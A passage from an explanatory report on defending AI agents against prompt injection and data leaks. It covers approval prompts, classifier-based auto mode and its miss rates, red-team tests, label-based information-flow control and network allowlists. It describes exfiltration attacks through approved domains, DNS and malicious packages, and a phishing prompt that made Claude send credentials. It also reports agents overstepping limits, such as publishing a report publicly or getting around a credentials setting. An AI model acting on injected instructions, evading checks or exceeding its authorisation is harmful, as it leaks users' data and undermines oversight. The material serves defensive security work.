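For agent-framework, there was no record to check. SafeDep notes that even the genuine 1.26.0 lacked one, so a missing record did not show that a version was malicious. There were two weaker signs of tampering. Read found no release matching 1.26.1 in Microsoft's repository, and both malicious versions consisted of a single file, whereas Microsoft normally published two. An automated rule could have refused the first malicious version for either reason, but a person would have had only minutes to notice either sign.

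Bloom found a problem in npm's Trusted Publishing that better records would not have solved. This feature lets a package's repository publish new releases directly, so developers do not need to store a long-lived password that an attacker could steal. According to Adebayo, npm identified the trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Unlike the ID, which stays with the original repository, a name can pass to a new owner.

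Bloom identified more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. Until then, an attacker might have been able to publish a malicious release through the approved route without stealing a credential, and a company that trusted every release from that route would have accepted it.

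## Checks on individual tool calls

A shop that pins and checks every package can still leak data if the model makes a harmful tool call. For example, an injected instruction might lead the assistant to email Mrs Lind's record to a stranger. But a tool call is only text until the agent program carries it out, so the program can check it first. It can ask the user or another model, or apply fixed rules about who may receive the data.

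### Asking the user

When Anthropic first released Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Other users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover whole programming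 languages such as Python, and so allow almost anything, because a Python program can do whatever its user can.

Anthropic measured attentiveness more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which another model decides whether to allow a command, and it blocked 937 of them (89%).

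Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

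The testers had nothing of their own to lose on the test system, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. Even so, the result is bad enough that a company should not rely on frequent prompts to prevent leaks. If the shop's clerk had to approve every email, she would probably stop comparing addresses long before the first wrong one appeared. One benefit of running commands in a sandbox is that it makes prompts rarer and therefore more useful.

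### Asking another model

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the feature checks. Tools that only read or search files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which developers can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to decide whether to block them. The classifier first makes a quick decision. If it decides to block the action, it considers the action again, reasoning at length.

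The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call. It also removes tool outputs, which keeps most hostile text away from the classifier. A separate scanner checks those outputs and adds a warning to the agent's context if one looks like a prompt injection.

Auto mode can also prevent accidental leaks. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the call, and the agent program asked the user what to do. Claude usually responds to a block by looking for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

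Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the feature:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as using a password the agent happened to find, goes beyond what the user authorised. The longer second look removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

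Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier does not check file edits.

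Data from real use favours auto mode, though less clearly than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results suggest that this advice works only if the reviewer has few such changes to review.

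### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts against each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data or money.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
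|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The results provide little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review made a larger measured difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, although more than one attack in 20 still worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Trajectory Labs tested both products through its own browser connection, so the results exclude any protections built into the companies' browser extensions.

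A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 720 attempts, this gives about 0.42%. But the attempts were not independent, because each scenario appeared ten times. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, and the repeats provide little evidence about untested attacks. If the 72 scenarios are the real sample, the limit is about 4.1%.

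Even the lower limit of 0.42% would be too high for the shop's mailbox, because someone who sent 250 hostile emails would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be much lower, but this test cannot rule out 0.42%.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100. If every attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An attacker could therefore reach 5–6% without learning anything from failed attempts. The observed figure may be lower than 9.5% because no attempt worked on some targets, or because Anthropic rounded the 0.1%.

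Neither limit from the Trajectory Labs test applies to an attacker who invents a new kind of attack. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run hostile code in up to 80% of his attempts. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, also consistently got past the defences of the company's GPT-5.5.

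### Testing the check separately from the model

An attack can fail because the model ignores it and never makes the tool call the attacker wanted. The check on tool calls is then untested, and it may still allow that call if a different attack gets the model to make it.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing the check directly. It uses ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tools. At each point in a task, it gives the check some calls that the task needs and some that it does not. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment. The necessary call changes the rent, and the attacker's call changes a different payment to send the money to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a check based only on the tool's name cannot distinguish them.

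The researchers weight each unnecessary call by the harm it could do and calculate

leakage = total weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of all the unnecessary calls offered.

Reading the wrong record has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects an outsider has a weight of 27. If the shop's check allowed an unnecessary database lookup but blocked an email to a stranger, its leakage on those two calls would be 1/28, or about 4%. If it blocked the lookup but allowed the email, its leakage would be 27/28, or about 96%. A check that blocked everything would have zero leakage, so the researchers also measure the share of necessary calls it allows.

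The researchers tested five defences, including auto mode. Two had almost the same leakage but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks they completed, so a stricter check does not have to be less useful. The scores also changed when the researchers repeated the same questions, so one trial is not enough to evaluate a check that relies on a model.

### When the call looks legitimate

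Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent evidence. He gives the example of a project whose instructions include downloading some files with a small helper program before running the tests. The helper is a malicious package that steals every file it can reach. Downloading files before a test is normal, so the command contains little that would lead the classifier to flag it.

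Auto mode has rules against running code from untrusted sources, but its default exceptions allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists. If a project listed agent-framework, that exception could have allowed the agent to install it on the afternoon when PyPI was serving the malicious versions. To detect the threat, the classifier would have needed information about the package that was not in the command or the conversation.

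The user can also supply the harmful instruction. In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and when Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

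Checking whether an action matches the user's wishes is a weak defence here, because the user did give the instruction. Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. It concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

Anthropic has since instructed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This should help in cases like the phishing exercise if the classifier recognises what the command does, but Anthropic did not report a new test with the same prompt in its August post. A deceived employee might also follow instructions to leave auto mode.

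When the researchers shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that other agents read those messages. The researchers added a distinctive string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control checks a tool call by applying rules to the data behind it, rather than judging whether the call looks safe. Each piece of data has a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written or influenced it. *SPA* (2026) traces these ideas to older models of computer security, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for integrity.

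When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces are. In symbols, if *x* and *y* have permitted readers S(*x*) and S(*y*), then

S(*x* and *y* combined) = S(*x*) ∩ S(*y*).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules for tool calls. The secrecy rule allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if untrusted data did not influence it. A developer can require both rules or accept a call that satisfies either one.

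Suppose Mrs Lind's email includes a forwarded message in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send her details to another address. The assistant uses the narrow tool that returns only a delivery date. Its context collects labels as follows:

| Step | New data | Label of the new data | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
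| 2 | Mrs Lind's email | Untrusted, for the shop and Mrs Lind | Untrusted, for the shop and Mrs Lind |
| 3 | The delivery date | Trusted, for the shop and Mrs Lind | Untrusted, for the shop and Mrs Lind |

If the model obeys the stranger and tries to email the date to the other address, the call breaks both rules, because the stranger is not a permitted reader and the model chose the call after reading untrusted text. The agent program blocks the call without having to recognise the attack.

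The correct reply to Mrs Lind satisfies the secrecy rule but breaks the integrity rule, because the model read her email before writing the reply. The shop therefore needs the policy that allows a call if it satisfies either rule. Under that policy, the hidden instruction could still make the assistant tell Mrs Lind something false, but could not make it email her details to a stranger.

Now suppose the assistant uses the general database tool, which also returns an internal note about the disputed payment. Only the shop may read that note, so only the shop may now read anything the model writes. The program blocks the reply to Mrs Lind even if it contains only the date. It has to be this cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output. A model could get past a filter that searches for sensitive words by paraphrasing a secret or splitting it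 across several requests, but doing so would not remove the label.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that keeps restrictive labels out of the main context. When a tool returns untrusted data, the agent program stores the data in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. If the task requires reading the data, a second model with no tools can read it and store its answer in another variable.

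For Mrs Lind's email, the main model could use the second model to extract an order number, then pass that number to the delivery tool and send the result to her address. It would choose all these steps from the clerk's request, before receiving any text from the email. Sometimes the next step depends on what the email contains. FIDES can then limit the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, which cannot contain an injected instruction.

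The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that tool calls cannot pass secret data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the assistant contacts the delivery firm only when a customer disputes a payment, the firm can infer the dispute from an otherwise harmless message. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid too many useful actions. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer could infer from timing or the size of network traffic.

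The table shows how FIDES performed on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of attacks that succeeded. The attack figures leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

| | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
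| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. The variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, although FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Newer models may do better still, but some failures do not depend on the model. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

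### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a related system, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on a design that Willison had suggested two years earlier (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In Willison's design, one model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. But hostile text can still make the second model return the wrong email address, which the first model's plan then uses.

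In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder, the interpreter marks the address as derived from the email. Before sending the reminder, it checks whether the address is trusted under the user's policy. If not, it can ask the user whether to proceed.

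CaMeL can also reduce the data sent to the model provider. The planning model needs only the user's request, so a company could use a hosted model for planning and run the second model on its own computer. The provider would then never receive the customer records.

CaMeL's designers say that it does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the policies, and frequent approval requests cause the same fatigue that affected Claude Code's users. Willison is also wary of any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

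Other researchers have since measured CaMeL's security and performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (2026) found that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and that it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL took 81.7 seconds per task instead of 6.3.

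All three papers propose competing defences, so their authors benefit if CaMeL looks expensive. CaMeL's performance also depends on the setup. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model writes its program before any tool has returned output, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. An ordinary agent can work this out as it runs. CaMeL costs less than FIDES, at least for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts the model costs for 17 such tasks at $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

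Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object more fundamentally in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete. They found two ways for secrets to escape it. In one, CaMeL did not track what a program reveals by skipping a step. In the other, tracking stopped at the code that restarts a failed program, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret gradually.

Their alternative is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved that, for any program in the language, changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of what an unauthorised observer sees, except by changing whether the program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which applies to the code that runs the agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all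 but two of 1,296 attacks. Turning on the policy checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

### Labels on shell commands

FIDES and CaMeL work best when each tool has a clear purpose, such as sending an email, but coding agents rely heavily on the shell, which can run any program on the computer. The text of a shell command may reveal little about what the program will do. Willison objects to auto mode for the same reason.

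*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies labels while the command is running. Each command starts with the label of the agent's context, and Flowsh adds the label of every file the command opens. Before the command can send anything over the network, Flowsh checks whether data with the current label may go to the destination. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command has finished and either the rules or the user allows them. It also stores labels with the files, so the labels still apply in later sessions.

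In the researchers' main example, an agent reads a paper containing hidden instructions to install a malicious package. The package then opens a confidential design document and tries to send it out. A user who had to approve each command would see only an installation and a harmless-looking comparison tool. Flowsh detects that a command influenced by untrusted text has opened a confidential file and holds the connection until the user decides whether to allow it.

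The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for shell work. They compared it with an agent that had to ask before any action that wasn't guaranteed to be safe.

| | Office and research tasks: completed / approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench: completed / approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|
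| Ordinary agent with approvals | 96.1% / 6.7 | 77.5% / 9.7 |
| Flowsh with approvals | 88.2% / 1.2 | 67.8% / 0.4 |
| Flowsh, blocking instead of asking | 58.8% / 0 | 61.8% / 0 |

In the attack tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker gained full control of the model's output as soon as the model read hostile text. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attacks without asking anyone. This is stronger evidence than results from a test in which the model itself might have resisted the attacks. Tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens than with the ordinary agent.

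Without approvals, Flowsh completed only six of the 27 runs that combined untrusted content with private data, but all 24 of the others. The shop's email assistant combines the two in almost every task, so it would still need a person to decide some cases.

The results with approvals come from a simulated user who always made the right decision. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts may not be enough. Flowsh's prompts tell the user more about what a command would do, but Kim and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

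Three other papers extend the use of labels. *SPIDES* (2026) applies them to agents that use a web browser. It costs an estimated $0.37–1.42 per task, compared with $0.17–0.66 for an unprotected agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a secondary agent keep using tools after it has read untrusted text, but uses labels to restrict what it may do. *CapLite* is designed for small models and used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the agent with no defence.

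### What labels miss

**Wrong labels.** The rules can fail when the labels are wrong. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used. The tests show that the rules work when the labels are right, but a real company doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. The shop might label its customer database as trusted because staff maintain it. But if the website's order form also writes delivery notes into the database, an outsider can put an instruction in a trusted record.

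Software sources raise the same problem. An example configuration in the Flowsh paper treats package registries as trusted and lets a command send private data anywhere if only trusted data has influenced the command. A compromised package could then send out private files, as long as nothing untrusted had already entered the context. Kim and colleagues point out that a company can remove this permission, but doing so leads to more approval requests.

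A single label can also cover too many destinations. Flowsh gives each website one label, but GitHub hosts both a company's private code and strangers' public projects. If the company allows confidential data to go to GitHub, Flowsh cannot distinguish an upload to the company's own project from an upload to an attacker's. Kim and colleagues suggest using the login credentials in each request to distinguish them. Auto mode now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

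Some actions run without being checked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could contact the outside world but mistakenly exempted one network diagnostic command. A researcher showed that this command could leak API keys through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

Tool-call checks are harder to apply to code that runs alongside the model, because that code can send data without a tool call. A label check on the shop's email tool would have approved a reply to Mrs Lind, and postmark-mcp would then have added its hidden recipient. Flowsh can monitor programs that the agent starts through its shell, but it trusts the rest of the computer, including the agent program. The agent-framework malware ran whenever Python started in an affected environment. In an agent built on that package,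 it could have run in the same process as the checks and sent out credentials without the model making any call.

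## Limiting where the network lets data go

Malware inside the agent program can avoid every check on tool calls, but it still needs a network connection to send out the data it steals. Egress control restricts those connections whatever the cause, so the same rule can stop both a tricked model and a malicious package from leaking data.

### From default refusal to an allowlist

Suppose the furniture shop's web developer asks Claude Code to install a calendar package and test it on the shop's website. This takes shell commands. Anthropic documents an optional sandbox around these commands, which controls their network access in four steps:

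1. The operating system blocks direct connections. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no link to the outside. On macOS, it can normally reach only the proxy described in the next step.
2. A proxy makes connections on the command's behalf. It runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, beyond the command's reach.
3. The proxy compares the host name that the command asks for, such as the name of a package registry, with an allowlist. The list starts empty.
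4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its network address and connects. If not, Claude Code asks for a decision or refuses, depending on the settings.

The first step prevents programs from bypassing the others. Programs learn about the proxy from environment variables. Malware could ignore those variables, but it would then have no network connection.

Network limits also depend on file limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warns that an agent with unrestricted access to files could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access. For example, a command might alter a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

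When a command tries to reach an unlisted host, the user can approve the host for the session or permanently. These prompts can cause the same fatigue as any others, and each permanent approval adds a host to the list. In auto mode, Claude instead names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. The proxy then allows access to them for that command only.

If the user has turned off permission checks, the proxy allows unlisted hosts as well. A company that relies on the allowlist should therefore turn on the strict setting, which blocks unlisted hosts in every mode. It also has to turn on the sandbox, which is off by default.

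### Checking the name or reading the request

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that does not decrypt it can read the host name but little else. If a command uploads files to GitHub, the proxy can identify GitHub but not the project that receives them. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, notes that host names alone do not reveal the exact page address or what the agent sends. Claude's web_fetch rule can check whole addresses because the tool makes the request itself.

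An inspecting proxy can read the whole request. The proxy presents its own certificate, a file that normally proves a website's identity, to the program and decrypts what the program sends. After checking the request, it opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The program must trust the proxy's certificate for this to work, so an administrator has to install that certificate inside the sandbox.

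Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting makes it decrypt traffic, but only to replace placeholders with real passwords in traffic to approved sites. The setting does not add content filtering.

Anthropic's documentation describes two limits of filtering traffic by host name. Approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can create a path for exfiltration. The proxy also relies on the host name the program supplies, so code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination. Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that inspects traffic for anyone who needs stronger guarantees. That proxy has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's allowlist and approval prompts no longer apply to the traffic it handles.

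The filter can also have faults. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two that could let commands reach hosts the user had not approved. Anthropic fixed them in November 2025 and March 2026.

### How Codex differs

Codex has a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a developer's computer have no network access until the user turns it on. But turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature. Enabling only the proxy leaves the network off. Filtered access therefore requires both settings, and a developer who turns on the network but forgets the proxy gets no filtering or warning from an allowlist.

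Codex can also run tasks on OpenAI's machines in two phases. During setup, scripts can use the internet and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a tricked model, but not from a malicious package that runs during setup.

| | Claude Code's command sandbox | Codex on the user's computer | Codex in OpenAI's cloud |
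|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Sandbox off | Network off | Network off after setup |
| Allowlist at the start | Empty | Empty | Empty, or a preset list |
| Limits on types of request | Only through a custom proxy | Available | Available |

The preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* contains 71 domains that developers commonly need, including GitHub's. The list saves work, but a project in one programming language needs only a few of them.

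Codex can also allow only the types of request that normally fetch information rather than submit it. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), this mode turns off one kind of connection entirely because the proxy cannot inspect the encrypted traffic to check that a request only reads data. The restriction would block an ordinary file upload, but it is weaker against small amounts of data, because a request to fetch a page can carry data in the address.

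### Files that left through Anthropic's own domain

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and blocks connections to most of the internet, except for destinations on an allowlist. The allowlist has to include Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it.

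In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that files could leave by this route. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a document disguised as a skill. The document contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account.

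The model followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate through the Files API, which stores files in a customer's Anthropic account. The request carried the attacker's key, so the file went into the attacker's account. The file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve anything.

The user had agreed to let Anthropic process the files on its servers, but the attack also let another customer read them. A check on the destination could not detect this, because the attacker's request went to the same host as an authorised one.

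PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route. PromptArmor gave no success rate for either model.

PromptArmor credits Johann Rehberger with finding the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and writes that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 but places it in Claude Code. On either account, Anthropic released Cowork with a weakness it already knew about.

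TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response. Anthropic later explained that a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts requests to the API and passes on only those that carry the token issued for that session, so it rejects requests with anyone else's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which removes an indirect route for data to leave.

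Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because the source of a request can be identified only there. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program, and the attacker's key was valid.

### What an approved domain allows

Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. After the Cowork case, it began to see each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain also approves everything a program can do there.

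This follows from what the proxy checks. Let *D* be the set of approved domains. For each domain *d*, let F(*d*) be the functions it offers and A(*d*) the accounts that a program could use there. A proxy that sees only the name cannot distinguish one function or account from another, so it permits

⋃ F(*d*) × A(*d*), for all *d* in *D*,

which means every function at every approved domain, with every account. In the Cowork case, F included both questions to Claude and file uploads, and A included the attacker's account. The fix left F mostly unchanged and reduced A to the user's own session.

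A proxy can also restrict which functions of an approved site an agent can use. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy handles its connections to GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this proxy checks the session's credential, the destination project and the branch (the line of work within the project) before it adds the real GitHub token. An upload to a stranger's project therefore fails even though GitHub is an approved site. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so it could not distinguish that upload from one to the correct project.

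Restricting the account would not be enough for the furniture shop. Its email service has to be on the allowlist, and an injected instruction can make the assistant email a stranger from the shop's own account. A list of allowed domains cannot control who receives those emails, so the shop would have to restrict the email tool itself, for example by letting it reply only to the customer who wrote.

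Three other demonstrations show how an approved domain can be unsafe.

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* showed that an image request could submit data to an attacker's form. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and the tests also exposed financial, legal and medical messages in full. PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, released its first fix on Tuesday and its last on January 11. The assistant's web search could also open any address, so data could still have leaked if Superhuman had corrected only the list of allowed image domains.

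In ForcedLeak, the domain on the list was safe when Salesforce added it, but its registration later expired. Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, still allowed images from it. Researchers at Noma Security bought the domain and received the email addresses of sales leads there. Salesforce recovered the domain, and The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that the company also stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. What an allowed domain does can therefore change without anyone editing the list, because the domain can get a new owner.

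The default list of allowed sites for the browser agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that records incoming requests and shows them to whoever set up the receiving page. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that the agent could send cloud credentials and source code to such a page, after getting around a setting meant to keep it from reading the credentials file. Google warned users about the risk of exfiltration when they first opened the product, and later listed the problem as a known issue it was working to fix. Until a fix arrives, Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

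The malicious agent-framework releases also sent the stolen data to a public service for inspecting requests. Developers use such services to test software, which probably explains how one got onto Antigravity's list. Before approving any site, a company should check whether a stranger can open an account there and read what others send.

### Name lookups and content scanners

Before a program can connect to a host name, it has to look up the network address for that name. The lookup may go to servers outside the company, so it can carry data out. The Claude Code flaw described earlier, which involved a network diagnostic command, leaked data this way. A network policy that restricts web traffic but not lookups is therefore incomplete.

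Whoever controls a domain name can change the address it resolves to, so a name on the allowlist could come to point at a machine inside the company, such as a server that hands out cloud credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect if a name resolves only to addresses on the user's own machine or to certain special local addresses, but it allows names that resolve to addresses on an ordinary private network.

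Codex is stricter by default and blocks private networks too. It refuses to connect if the lookup fails or takes too long. OpenAI describes the check as a best effort that reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If an attacker might control the lookups, OpenAI advises enforcing the limits at a lower level of the network as well.

Content scanners search outgoing requests for data that should not leave the network. Like the scanners that check an agent's memory files, they find only the forms of data they recognise, so a request can pass the scan and still contain private data.

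Scanners depend on decryption as well. In the documentation for a sandbox tool, zekker6 notes that rules for redacting and filtering encrypted requests do not work when decryption is off. The tool logs a warning in that case. Without the warning, a company could write rules and never learn that they were not being applied.

### What a tighter policy costs

**Broken installations.** Modern software downloads its parts from many hosts, often without the developer knowing which ones. A user describes a common failure in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex additional allowed domains doesn't work*. A website that uses Google's fonts gets the style rules from one host and the font files from another, and the build fails if either exact hostname is missing from the allowlist. OpenAI says finding the right domains may take some trial and error.

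Some programs fail even when the host is on the list. Most database drivers open their own connections instead of using Claude Code's proxy, and the sandbox blocks them. Anthropic suggests running such programs outside the sandbox. If the shop's web developer did this to test the site against the customer database, the test command could reach any host and read anything the developer can. Anthropic advises reviewing any script run this way each time it runs, because Claude may be able to edit it.

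Such exceptions are probably the most serious drawback, since they tend to cover the programs that handle the most private data. A company could avoid some of them by giving the agent a narrow tool for the task, such as the lookup that returns only a delivery date.

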